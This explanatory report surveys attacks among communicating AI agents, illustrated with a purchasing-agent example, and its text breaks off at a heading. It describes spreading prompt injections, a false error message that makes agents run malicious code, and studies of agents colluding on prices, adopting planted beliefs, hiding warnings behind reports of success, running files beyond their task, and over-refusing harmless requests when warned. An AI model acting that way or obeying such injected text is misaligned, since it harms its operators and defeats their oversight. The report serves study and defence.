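# Security threats between communicating AI agents: Byzantine agents, adversarial prompts and the limits of centralised trust

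## How AI agents exchange messages and what an attacker can control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads messages, decides what to do and acts through tools such as a database, a web browser or a payment account. When firms connect their agents, one agent can ask another for a price, give it a task or act on its report. Security research on such systems starts from the concern that one hostile or compromised participant can harm the rest. It may lie, pose as another agent, or pass along text that makes the next agent act against its owner's interests. Because agents act on each other's output, the harm can appear far from where the attacker got in.

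*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps state from one turn to the next, plans a series of actions, and changes things outside itself through tools or messages to other agents. A plain chatbot only answers one question at a time. An agent's memory consists of the conversation in the model's context, a store that lasts for one session, a long-term store that survives between sessions, and learned patterns of tool use.

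*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as having at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs affect one another. The number of models does not matter, so five agents running on one model can form a multi-agent system. A program that drafts, criticises and corrects its own answer is not a multi-agent system if all of this happens inside a single participant.

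### A purchasing agent and its counterparts

Suppose a restaurant group runs a purchasing agent that can read the group's stock records and spend up to a fixed amount. To buy flour, it deals with a mill's supplier agent, a payments company's payment agent and a haulier's shipping agent. The four owners have no common manager, and none of them can inspect another's software. This example is invented, but it closely resembles one in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026), in which a restaurant manager's agent places an urgent order for ingredients with supplier agents.

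Inside the restaurant group, one program might direct the others. This *orchestrator* would have one agent check the stock and another compare prices, then combine their results into an order. Agents from different firms are closer to peers. The supplier agent and the shipping agent can agree on a delivery slot, and neither has to obey the other. Real deployments are likely to combine the two arrangements, with an orchestrator inside each firm and peers between firms.

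Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents built on current models work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and a defined reply. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals. Appointing a leader did not help much when swarms of agents were set to build a computer game. A prompt that made one agent the chief executive produced games about as bad as those from a prompt that only told the agents to form teams.

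The *topology* of a group of agents is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next, and in a ring the last agent also links back to the first. A tree has managers and sub-managers. In a star, every agent talks only to the one at the centre, so five agents need four links. In a complete graph, everyone can talk to everyone, so five agents have ten links. The topology affects how many steps a bad message needs to reach a given agent and which agents it must pass through. The purchasing agent is at the centre of a star as long as the mill, the payments company and the haulier deal only with it. Once the mill's agent talks directly to the haulier's, some of the information that reaches the purchasing agent has already passed between those two in messages it did not see.

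Agents can also affect one another without sending messages. If several of the restaurant group's agents share a file of notes on suppliers, a false note about the mill's bank details will reach every agent that opens the file, perhaps weeks after the note's author has gone. Yang and colleagues therefore treat this as a separate route from messaging. It is also harder to spot because, as Chu points out, adding the false note looks like an ordinary write and the later access that causes harm looks like an ordinary read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

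### One exchange, step by step

Agents from different firms need a common format to exchange messages. One such format is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and by August 2026, when the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 150 organisations supported it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact.

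The *agent card* is a file that the mill publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. It lists the supplier agent's identity and skills, the addresses where the agent accepts requests, and the login method it requires. The purchasing agent fetches the card and uses the first listed address whose format it supports. Someone must first direct the purchasing agent to the mill, because A2A has no standard registry of agents. A signature on the card can reveal tampering, but it can't show whether the firm that holds the signing key should get the order.

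Next the purchasing agent sends a *message*, such as a request for 400 kilograms of flour by Thursday. The supplier agent can answer a simple question with another message. For longer work it opens a *task* with its own identifier, and the purchasing agent tracks the task's status from submitted to working and then to completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the mill has run out, its agent can pause the task to ask whether another flour would do. It can also pause to wait for a credential or a person's approval. The task's final output, here a confirmed order, is called the *artifact*.

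A conversation has only two participants, and its messages and tasks share a context identifier, which acts as a session identifier. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes networks in which each intermediary in a chain generates new context and task identifiers for the requests it receives. If the supplier agent asks the shipping agent for a delivery slot, it starts a new conversation whose identifiers don't link it to the restaurant group's order.

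A2A also assumes that the remote agent is opaque. The purchasing agent receives a card, a task identifier and a series of status updates, but it cannot see the tools, memory, model or plan of the mill's agent. Firms have good commercial reasons to want this opacity, and it lets them build their agents as they like. However, the purchasing agent cannot check how the mill's agent reached its answer or what that agent had read.

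The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* distinguishes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, from A2A, which connects agents to each other. The purchasing agent would use MCP to query its own stock database, where the input and output have a fixed description and the restaurant group controls the connection. It would use A2A to deal with the mill's agent, which may haggle, ask questions and decide how to do the work. Payment needs further protocols. Jones and Blount use one called UCP for the checkout and another called AP2 for proof that somebody authorised the purchase.

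### Instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text

At almost every step of that exchange, a language model receives text written by someone else, including the skill descriptions on the card and the supplier agent's questions and final report. The model generates text by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the text it has been given. That text includes both its operator's instructions and the mill's report.

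*Prompt injection* exploits this. The attacker places an adversarial prompt, which is text written to make a model behave against its operator's wishes, in content the agent will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve it. In the purchasing example, the shipping agent's report on a delay might include an instruction to pay the freight charge into a different account. The purchasing agent may carry out that instruction even though the report is supposed to be information.

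Database programmers solved a similar problem, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. The programmers fixed the command in advance and passed the outside content separately, so that the database engine could never read that content as a command. David C argues that no such cure exists for language models, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'". The article calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that a less privileged party can trick it into using. It therefore recommends limiting the damage. Among other measures, a model should hold no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. This rule works well for an assistant that summarises email, but badly for the purchasing agent, which has to spend money after reading what suppliers write.

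Developers wrap each piece of text in tags that label it as the system's, the user's or a tool's, and they train the model to give some labels more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the model's internal activity reflects those labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Then they ran the classifier on a real conversation. In one open model, the tags made little difference to how the classifier read passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. It classed them as reasoning with a probability of 85% when the tags were right, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the tags marked everything as user text.

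This confusion raises the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak private data, the rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of trials on every model but one. Text that imitated a trusted role succeeded in 56 to 70% of trials. These were OpenAI models from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the gap suggests that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks without reliably tracking where text came from.

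A model's internal state can contain information about which text is an instruction. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same command twice, once as a request to execute and once as part of a note to summarise, and varied the quotation marks so that formatting did not reveal the difference. A classifier that read the models' internal states separated the two cases with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then altered one model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data. Changes in the middle layers of the network never affected which tool the model chose, while changes in later layers switched the choice in 82 to 98% of cases. The information is therefore present early, but does not by itself control what the model does. The apparent conflict with the results of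 Ye and colleagues is probably because they tested disguised text, while the notes in Yu and colleagues' study were not disguised.

It is harder for an agent to decide how much authority a message carries when the message comes from another agent. Chu gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator, user and, last, the environment, and observes that many agents in practice treat text from the environment as if it ranked high. A peer agent has no fixed place in that order, and other agents tend to trust it according to its role. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its own models to treat messages from other agents. An orchestrator counts as the operator or user of its subagents, so its instructions carry authority. The model should treat anything its subagents send back, or anything from an outside agent, as information and should not obey commands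 in it. This is a training goal and does not guarantee how a model will behave. Even a model that met it perfectly would still take orders from an orchestrator controlled by an attacker.

A2A does not settle the question either. In Ghumare's sample code, the agent requesting work labels its message with the role "user", and the receiving server extracts the text and passes it directly to its own agent. A request that reaches the mill this way may be a customer's instruction, but a stranger's request can look the same. Developers decide how much authority the label carries in their own systems.

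### Where an attacker can stand

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by starting position.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| A1, outside | Content or services beyond the system's boundary | A web page with flour prices that an agent reads |
| A2, user | An authorised way of giving an agent requests | An employee who uses the purchasing agent to order goods for himself |
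| A3, member | One or more of the participating agents | The haulier's shipping agent, after a break-in or because the haulier is dishonest |
| A4, infrastructure | Components that the agents share, such as a coordinator, router, memory store or monitor | The service that relays messages between the firms |

A group member that may behave arbitrarily, including by lying and by telling different agents different things, has long been called a *Byzantine agent*. The cause may be a fault, a compromise or intent. Classical results set limits on how many such agents a group can contain and still be sure of reaching agreement.

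Attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. One hostile member may only be able to send messages, while another can also change the routing or write to shared memory, and some attackers persist for months. An attacker can also get the benefits of a position without holding it. For example, a false price on a web page is outside content, but once the supplier agent repeats it, the purchasing agent receives it as a statement from a business partner.

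Whether an agent counts as a member of the system also depends on where one draws the boundary. The haulier's agent is a member if the system consists of all four firms, but an outsider if it consists only of the restaurant group's own agents. Researchers have mostly avoided this difficulty by fixing the membership in advance, as in 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited. In an open market, new agents keep arriving and some create others, so a claim that a system withstands a certain share of hostile agents means little until somebody has defined what counts as an agent.

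### When the failure depends on several agents

Some attacks on multi-agent systems do not depend on the relation between the agents. If the purchasing agent reads a poisoned web page and overpays, the mill and the haulier may be irrelevant. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by removing the relation between the agents, running the attack again and seeing how much of its effect remains.

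A failure is *inherited* if it stays much the same as it was in a single agent. It is *amplified* if it was already possible in a single agent but interaction made it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful. For example, an injection that fools the shipping agent, which cannot spend money, does more damage once that agent's report carries it to the purchasing agent, which can. A third kind of failure appears only through *composition*. The mill and the haulier might each send a harmless-looking fragment, and the two together might form an instruction that neither contains alone.

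The last kind is *structurally multi-agent*, meaning that the property under attack exists only among several agents, so there is no single-agent version to compare. Price-fixing is an example. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents sell the same good, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel between them, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A single seller cannot collude, so the useful comparison keeps the sellers and varies what connects them. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public price list, so the collusion did not need private messages.

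The test also helps in interpreting more alarming figures. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models of mid-2025 the same harmful request by different routes. All 18 carried it out when it came from a peer agent, 17 when it came directly from a user, and 15 when it came from a retrieved document. Peer agents probably do amplify the threat, but only one more model complied with a peer than with a user, and three more than with a document, so most of the weakness was present without a second agent.

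Few studies allow even that check. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, six of the 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects ran the attack on a single agent for comparison, and 12 of the 36 evaluations of effects with no single-agent counterpart varied the relation in question. The others may well have found real attacks, but their results cannot show how much of the harm came from agents talking to each other. Their success rates are also hard to compare, because one study may count messages, another agents and a third complete runs.

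## Malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attacker can often reach one agent but needs something that only another agent can do. Suppose someone hides an adversarial prompt in a web page about road closures, and the haulier's shipping agent reads the page. The purchasing agent, which can spend money, never opens it. For the attack to reach the purchasing agent, the shipping agent must treat the hidden text as an instruction and pass it on in a message, usually while rewriting what it read as a summary or a request. The purchasing agent receives the message from a known business partner and may act on it. If it also saves the message in its notes, the instruction can return in a later session, even after the attacker has taken the page down.

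The attack can fail at any of these steps. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured two of them separately in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. Adversarial text in tool outputs made an agent step outside its permitted role in 43% of attempts, and adversarial text in messages between agents did so in 31%. If the two steps were independent, about 13% of attacks would get through both. For each attack, the researchers reported the worst result among three older models, so most systems should do better. But they used a fixed set of 50 texts for each attack, and an attacker who kept adapting might succeed more often. Lupinacci and colleagues found instead that more models obeyed a peer than a document, though they counted models rather than attempts.

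Malicious instructions can survive being reworded as they pass between agents. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, followed hostile instructions through a simulated laboratory and found that agents mostly passed them on in new wording. In one run, the first agent sent a colleague an urgent order to drop all other projects. The colleague told the laboratory's manager agent that it was complying. The manager then asked the robot engineer to get the equipment ready, and added that a colleague had confirmed the safety protocols. By then the instruction looked like an ordinary work order, with an endorsement that nobody had given in good faith.

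A similar change can happen when a request crosses from one protocol to another. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes an agent that reads hostile content through MCP, calls an internal tool, and then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent. The second agent inherits the first agent's trust and deals with an outside service under the first one's identity. Syed's text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires on 3 December 2026. It describes a plausible route but gives no figures on how often it works. A preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), adds the reverse route, in which a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one over A2A to reach capabilities behind MCP. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, a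 Russian news report from October based on this research, makes the stronger claim that agents have learned to infect one another with commands through trusted MCP links.

### The first demonstrations, in 2024

Researchers describe these attacks in terms borrowed from epidemiology. An agent is infected once it has taken up the malicious instruction and can pass it on, though the exact criteria differ from study to study.

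Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Each agent had a record of its recent chats and an album of recent images. In every round the program paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked the other a question about it, and the image then went into the other agent's album. The researchers altered one image so that agents tended to pick it whatever they planned to discuss, and produced a fixed harmful sentence when they saw it.

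With 256 agents and the altered image in one album, 23% of the agents had produced the sentence by round 8, 94% by round 16 and nearly all by round 24. More varied conversation slowed the spread only a little, with 88 to 92% of agents having produced the sentence by round 16. In the million-agent run, almost every agent had produced it before round 32, although that run started with copies of the image in 1,024 albums to save computation.

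The attack spread quickly in large part because the simulation software copied the image exactly at every step, so no agent had to repeat anything faithfully. When Gu and colleagues tried a persuasive text instead, it infected no agents. Infection also sometimes stalled when they limited how much they could alter the image. The image still spread from album to album, but the agents that held it stopped producing the exact sentence, often because they added other words.

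Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed later that year that malicious text could also spread between agents. Their attack, Prompt Infection, is an adversarial prompt that gets each agent to repeat it to the next while also pursuing a harmful aim, such as stealing data or running a scam. It worked whether agents shared all their messages or only some. In simulated societies of 10 to 50 agents, the agents retrieved memories partly by importance score, so hostile messages with high scores circulated for longer.

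### Persuasion between newer models

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and gave the agents real work. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. They point out that in the earlier attacks that spread through shared memory, the system's architecture did the copying. They wanted to know whether one agent could persuade others through ordinary messages.

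Six agents, each with a memory file, shared a coding project in which they could edit files, run commands and send each other private messages. The researchers wrote a belief, and the drive to spread it, into the standing instructions of one agent, which could only send messages. Some beliefs were benign, such as a deep concern for whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI systems over people. Another language model had refined the wording over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end of the run.

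The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. Benign beliefs spread more widely. In one run, a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up a project to translate whale calls and wrote code for it. They also planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email access. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, the agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos, and left scripts to restore the message when the shared environment restarted. Agents in the harmful runs often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined. More serious actions were rare, and the agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 trials.

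Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Agents with no existing task or identity were easier to convert, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The tests also favoured the attacker, who had full control of one agent and a text that a search procedure had tuned for the attack. An outsider who can only plant text on a web page would first have to gain control of an agent.

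### When an outbreak grows

Whether a malicious instruction keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each compromised agent converts. Suppose each one contacts four peers and converts each peer with probability 0.2. The first agent then converts 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 peers on average, those convert 0.64 more, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Such an outbreak tends to die out. If the probability is 0.4, each compromised agent converts 1.6 peers on average, and the fifth generation contains about ten agents on average. Even then, the first agent has a 13% chance of converting none of its peers, and the outbreak has about a 23% chance of dying out at some point.

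Papadopoulos and colleagues express the threshold as a number of contacts. If an infected agent infects each peer it meets with probability *p*, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/*p* others. The threshold is five contacts when *p* is 0.2 and 2.5 when *p* is 0.4.

Agents can also recover, for example when newer material pushes the hostile text out of memory. Gu and colleagues included this in their model of random pairs. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

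*dc/dt* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is divided by two because only the agent that asks the question can pass the image on, and half of the agents ask in each round. The factor (1 − *c*) accounts for carriers whose partners already have the image and so can't be newly infected. The last term counts recoveries. If β is at most 2γ, the infection dies out whatever its starting size. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β at 0.4 and γ at 0.1, half of the agents become carriers, while doubling the recovery rate γ to 0.2 ends the outbreak. A defender can therefore lower β by making agents harder to infect, or raise γ by clearing their memories sooner.

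In the model, even a huge population offers little protection. When β is 1 and no agent recovers, the time to infect nearly everyone grows with the logarithm of the population, so infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 rounds longer than infecting a million.

Real systems break most of the assumptions behind these calculations. The four firms in the purchasing example have only four agents, so an outbreak soon has no new agents to reach. But the same agents talk repeatedly, and each conversation is another chance for an infected agent to convert the other. Conversions are also unlikely to be independent, because agents built on the same model share its weaknesses. A text that converts one will probably convert many, while a text that fails once may fail everywhere. An average probability of 0.2 could mean that every agent is slightly vulnerable, or that a fifth of the agents always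 give way. The probability can also change as agents reword the message, and a shared file can expose agents that the infected one has never contacted.

### Blocked agents and the shape of the network

A spreading instruction can do damage without making any agent leak data or misuse a tool. In *CORBA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) studied one that makes an agent give the same useless response whenever its turn comes and pass the instruction to its neighbours, which do the same. The group wastes computing time and stops doing its job. In the purchasing example, nobody would order the flour. Because nothing in the instruction looks harmful, a model's safety training is poorly suited to catching it.

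Zhou and colleagues ran the attack in two open frameworks for building groups of agents, AutoGen and Camel, with four models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In groups of ten that could all see each other's messages, the attack blocked between 30 and 92% of the agents, depending on the model and framework. A simpler injection that did not repeat itself blocked between 31 and 64%. In groups of three, the simpler attack did as well or better in six of the eight combinations of model and framework. The self-repeating design began to help only in larger groups, and even among ten agents it made little difference with GPT-3.5.

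Earlier work, including the 2024 study NetSafe, had found that topology strongly affects security. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the attack in five topologies, starting each run from a random agent.

| Topology | Share of agents blocked, range over four models | Turns until the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 78–88% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 4.9–7.6 |
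| Random | 67–75% | 5.8–6.3 |

In a star topology, a message from any agent can reach every other agent in two steps, which probably explains why the star was both the fastest and the most vulnerable. Under the formal definition of the attack, every reachable agent ends up blocked, but the measured share of blocked agents stayed below 100% in all five topologies, presumably because the models did not always comply.

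An agent in the middle can also slow an attack down. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried an arrangement in which the infected agent could contact only one other agent, which could contact all the rest. Few agents adopted the belief, because it usually failed to get past the second step. The blocking attack only requires an intermediary to repeat an instruction, whereas a mind virus requires one that is convinced enough to persuade others. The effect of a topology therefore depends on what the agents at its junctions do with a message. Yang and colleagues warn that a change of architecture often alters several things at once, including which agents share memory and which hold permissions, so a difference in results between two designs may have little to do with their topology.

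### Persistence in memory

Agents store what they read as summaries, plans and other material that can outlast the original exchange, so the length of an agent's memory affects how malicious instructions spread. When Gu and colleagues cut the album from ten images to two, the share of agents producing the harmful sentence at round 16 fell from 89% to 56% in one version of the test. The share still reached 90%, but about six rounds later than with ten images.

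Papadopoulos and colleagues tested persistence more directly by arranging agents in a chain. Two agents exchanged messages in a short session, and the program then erased the conversation. When an agent next started up, it had only its files, including a memory file and a description of its character and aims that the software added to its instructions. A new agent counted as infected if its files contained material that was likely to make it spread the message again. The researchers followed some chains for ten steps.

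Several of the messages kept spreading at about the same rate even as they lost their original meaning. A text about American dominance began as a claim that agents existed only because of American technology. After several retellings, it was about their dependence on the Linux servers they ran on. In another chain, a call for AI rights became only the practice of treating each new agent as real. Some of this drift came from the agents' existing character files, whose standard advice on being helpful blended with the new ideas. The rest came from agents retelling the message in their own words, usually in a form they found more acceptable. The messages that kept their meaning tended to be those that got agents to copy some of the text word for word.

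This makes cleanup difficult. If the purchasing agent has saved a false payment instruction as a note and later used the note to write a plan, removing the web page and disconnecting the shipping agent will leave both the note and the plan in place, and a search for the attacker's original wording may miss them. To repair the damage, the restaurant group needs to know which stored items came from which messages. Whether it can trace them depends on how the system stores and copies its state, as Yang and colleagues note.

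### Influence without a command

All the attacks described so far contain an instruction or an argument that a careful reader could find. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal prompting, which uses neither. It biases a model towards a concept with text that is unrelated in meaning to that concept. For instance, a string of numbers might make a model name a certain animal more often. The researchers prompted one agent in a network of six this way and measured how often the others brought up the concept.

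The bias reached the whole network in both topologies the researchers tried. It weakened as it spread, but the agents still mentioned the concept more often than usual. The researchers also found signs that a single agent prompted this way can make others in the network less truthful. A filter that looks for hostile commands would find little in such an exchange, since neither the sender nor the receiver has to produce any.

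The first version of the paper had "viral misalignment" in its title. The version listed by the machine learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, describes the spread of subliminal biases, which fits the evidence better. An agent that favours a certain word, or gives somewhat less truthful answers, is very different from one that pursues a harmful goal. The effect also weakens as it passes from agent to agent, so it is less likely than a self-copying instruction to spread through a large population. A small bias could still matter, for example if several agents compare suppliers and all slightly favour the same one.

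### The cost of suspicion

Agents that distrust their peers are harder to infect, but they may also cooperate less well. Peigné and colleagues measured both effects in their simulated chemistry laboratory, which had seven agents with different roles, including a manager that assigned work and an engineer that operated the laboratory's robot. The agents normally worked to find better conditions for growing certain porous crystals. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a randomly chosen agent, other than the manager or engineer, a malicious instruction intended to make the laboratory cause an explosion. They excluded the manager because of its authority, and the engineer because it would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the instruction.

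The researchers tried four defences. A passive instruction told every agent to beware of suspicious messages, and an active instruction also told it to work against their spread. The other two defences, which they called vaccines, put a false memory into each agent's history. In the passive version the agent remembered receiving a malicious request and refusing it, and in the active version it also remembered warning its colleagues. These memories concerned unrelated incidents, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. The researchers ran each defence, and a condition with no defence, 36 times on each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

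To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents from undefended runs, each with a history of seven messages. They added a defence and gave the agents unusual but harmless requests. The averages over the five models were as follows.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
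| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The two instructions reduced cooperation, while the vaccines on average did not. The active vaccine also prevented the most explosions, although its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error. One possible reason for the difference in cooperation is that a remembered incident gives the model an example of what to refuse, while a general warning can apply to anything odd.

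Some models behaved very differently from the average. On the later of two versions of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests that the agents accepted fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instruction and 17% with the active one. On GPT-3.5, the instructions made explosions more common, and the share of runs without one fell from 86% to 72% and 67% respectively. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half of its undefended runs, and the passive instruction did not change that rate.

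These results cover one laboratory, one kind of harm and 12 malicious prompts, and Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple attacks. Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of teamwork, since a group might refuse them and still finish its task. But the warning that protected agents against mind viruses in the newer work resembles the passive instruction here, so a firm that adopts such a warning should check how it affects ordinary business. If the mill runs out of flour and its agent offers a substitute, the request is unusual but harmless, and a purchasing agent that turned down half of such offers would leave the restaurants short.

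## How a relayed request reaches tools and data it should not

A purchasing agent that accepts unusual but reasonable requests is useful to the restaurant group, but it gives outsiders a way to use its permissions. An attacker needs only one route by which text from outsiders can reach an agent that can do something they can't, such as spend money, run a program or read staff records. The malicious instruction doesn't have to spread through a population of agents.

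### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler put its debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

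The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the change. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. The problem arose because the compiler acted partly on its own authority and partly on the user's, and had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Nobody had broken into the compiler, and each of its permissions made sense.

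A chain of agents can contain several such deputies. For example, a false notice on a freight website might demand a release charge, payable to a given account, before flour can leave the depot. The shipping agent reads the notice and reports that an unpaid charge is holding up the delivery. The purchasing agent adds the charge to its order plan and asks the payment agent to pay it. The purchasing agent can confirm that the report came from the haulier and concerns a real delivery. The payment agent can confirm that the request came from an agent with authority to spend, and that the amount is within its limit. Neither can see that a stranger supplied the account number, so the attacker can get the restaurant group's money even if all three firms are honest.

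### Control-flow hijacking

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests attacks of this kind on working software. When one agent in a group reports that a step failed, the orchestrator chooses another agent or another method. The researchers use the term metadata for the status reports, error messages and progress updates that guide these choices, and distinguish it from the content that agents produce. In *control-flow hijacking*, an attacker disguises outside content as metadata, which changes which agent acts next and what it does.

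In the simplest version, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. An attacker has written a false error message into the file, claiming that the system can open it only by running it as a program. The file-reading agent passes this on as an ordinary error, and the orchestrator asks another agent to run the file. When that agent runs it, the attacker gains control of the machine.

The researchers tested this attack on AutoGen and two similar open-source frameworks, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models that are now old. The table gives results for a version that began on a web page. Each figure for this attack comes from 60 trials. The last row shows what happened when a user openly asked for the same harmful action.

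| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |
| Direct request, average over systems | 0% | 6% | 37% | 41% |

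GPT-4o never carried out the request when asked directly, but the attack through the web page succeeded against it in more than half of the trials in every system. The attack also worked when the agents took turns in a fixed order, so it does not depend on an orchestrator choosing the wrong agent. In AutoGen, the attack succeeded in up to 65% of trials when the page showed the same text only as an image, although this version rarely or never worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

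The comparison with a direct request may overstate the effect of relaying. The direct request named the harmful action, while the web page disguised it as a way around an error. None of the baselines gave the disguised content to a single agent that held all the tools, so the study cannot separate the effect of the relay from that of the disguise. Triedman and colleagues also tried three older styles of prompt injection, which succeeded in at most 1% of trials, and concluded that hijacking exploits a different weakness. The models may instead have learned to recognise the older styles, which would be consistent with the results of Ye and colleagues.

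The logs are better evidence that the group matters, because in several runs one agent noticed the danger and the system went ahead anyway. One agent's refusal or warning protects the system only if it reaches the agent that decides what happens next. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote one with a note that nobody should run it, and a third agent ran it.

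Yang and colleagues traced a later control-flow hijacking case, CFH-Hard, through its stages. Content from outside enters the system, and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can run code or send email. If the orchestrator revises its plan on the way, the attacker's influence can also persist in the stored plan. At each stage a local check may find nothing wrong, because the system has permission to read the content, the intermediate task looks reasonable, and the immediate sender is allowed to request the final action. Detecting the violation requires following the request back to its source and comparing the action with what the user originally authorised.

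### How origin, purpose and scope disappear

Yang and colleagues describe the underlying failure as the loss of a request's origin, purpose or scope as agents delegate it to one another. In the purchasing example, any of the three can be lost during ordinary work.

When an agent summarises its sources, the recipient may be unable to tell where a claim came from. The haulier's shipping agent may have read ten pages, nine of them reliable, and included one sentence about a charge in its report. Unless the report says which page that sentence came from, the purchasing agent can only judge it by the haulier's reputation. A valid signature would not help, because it would only show that the haulier's agent sent the message.

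Breaking a request into steps tends to strip out its purpose. The manager asked for flour by Thursday, and one step in the resulting plan is to pay a charge. An agent that receives only that step cannot tell whether the payment serves the manager's aim. A2A does little to preserve the purpose. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* points out that an A2A message has no standard field for the skill or operation the sender wants, and a task has none for its objective. The receiving agent infers both from free text, so a rule such as "this caller may ask for quotes but not for payments" has no definite field to check when the request arrives.

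Delegating a request usually drops its limits. The manager approved one order, but the purchasing agent's credentials typically allow it to spend up to its limit on anything. AGNTCY calls this standing authority, as opposed to authority that ends with a single task. Standing authority spares the agent from needing a new permission for every purchase, but it also covers purchases the manager never considered. Triedman and colleagues saw by accident how far an agent with broad permissions can stray. They asked a system to describe a harmless file that shared a folder with several attack files. It finished the task, then explored the folder on its own, found one of the attack files and ran it.

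Agents could attach the missing information to every message, but it is hard to keep accurate when they rewrite what they read. If the purchasing agent merges a haulier's report, a manager's request and a price list into one plan, a single label can't describe where every part came from. Labelling the whole plan as untrusted would block most useful work, and labelling it with the manager's authority would recreate the problem. Yang and colleagues list preserving purpose, scope and provenance through such rewriting as an open challenge.

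### Permissions that new agents inherit

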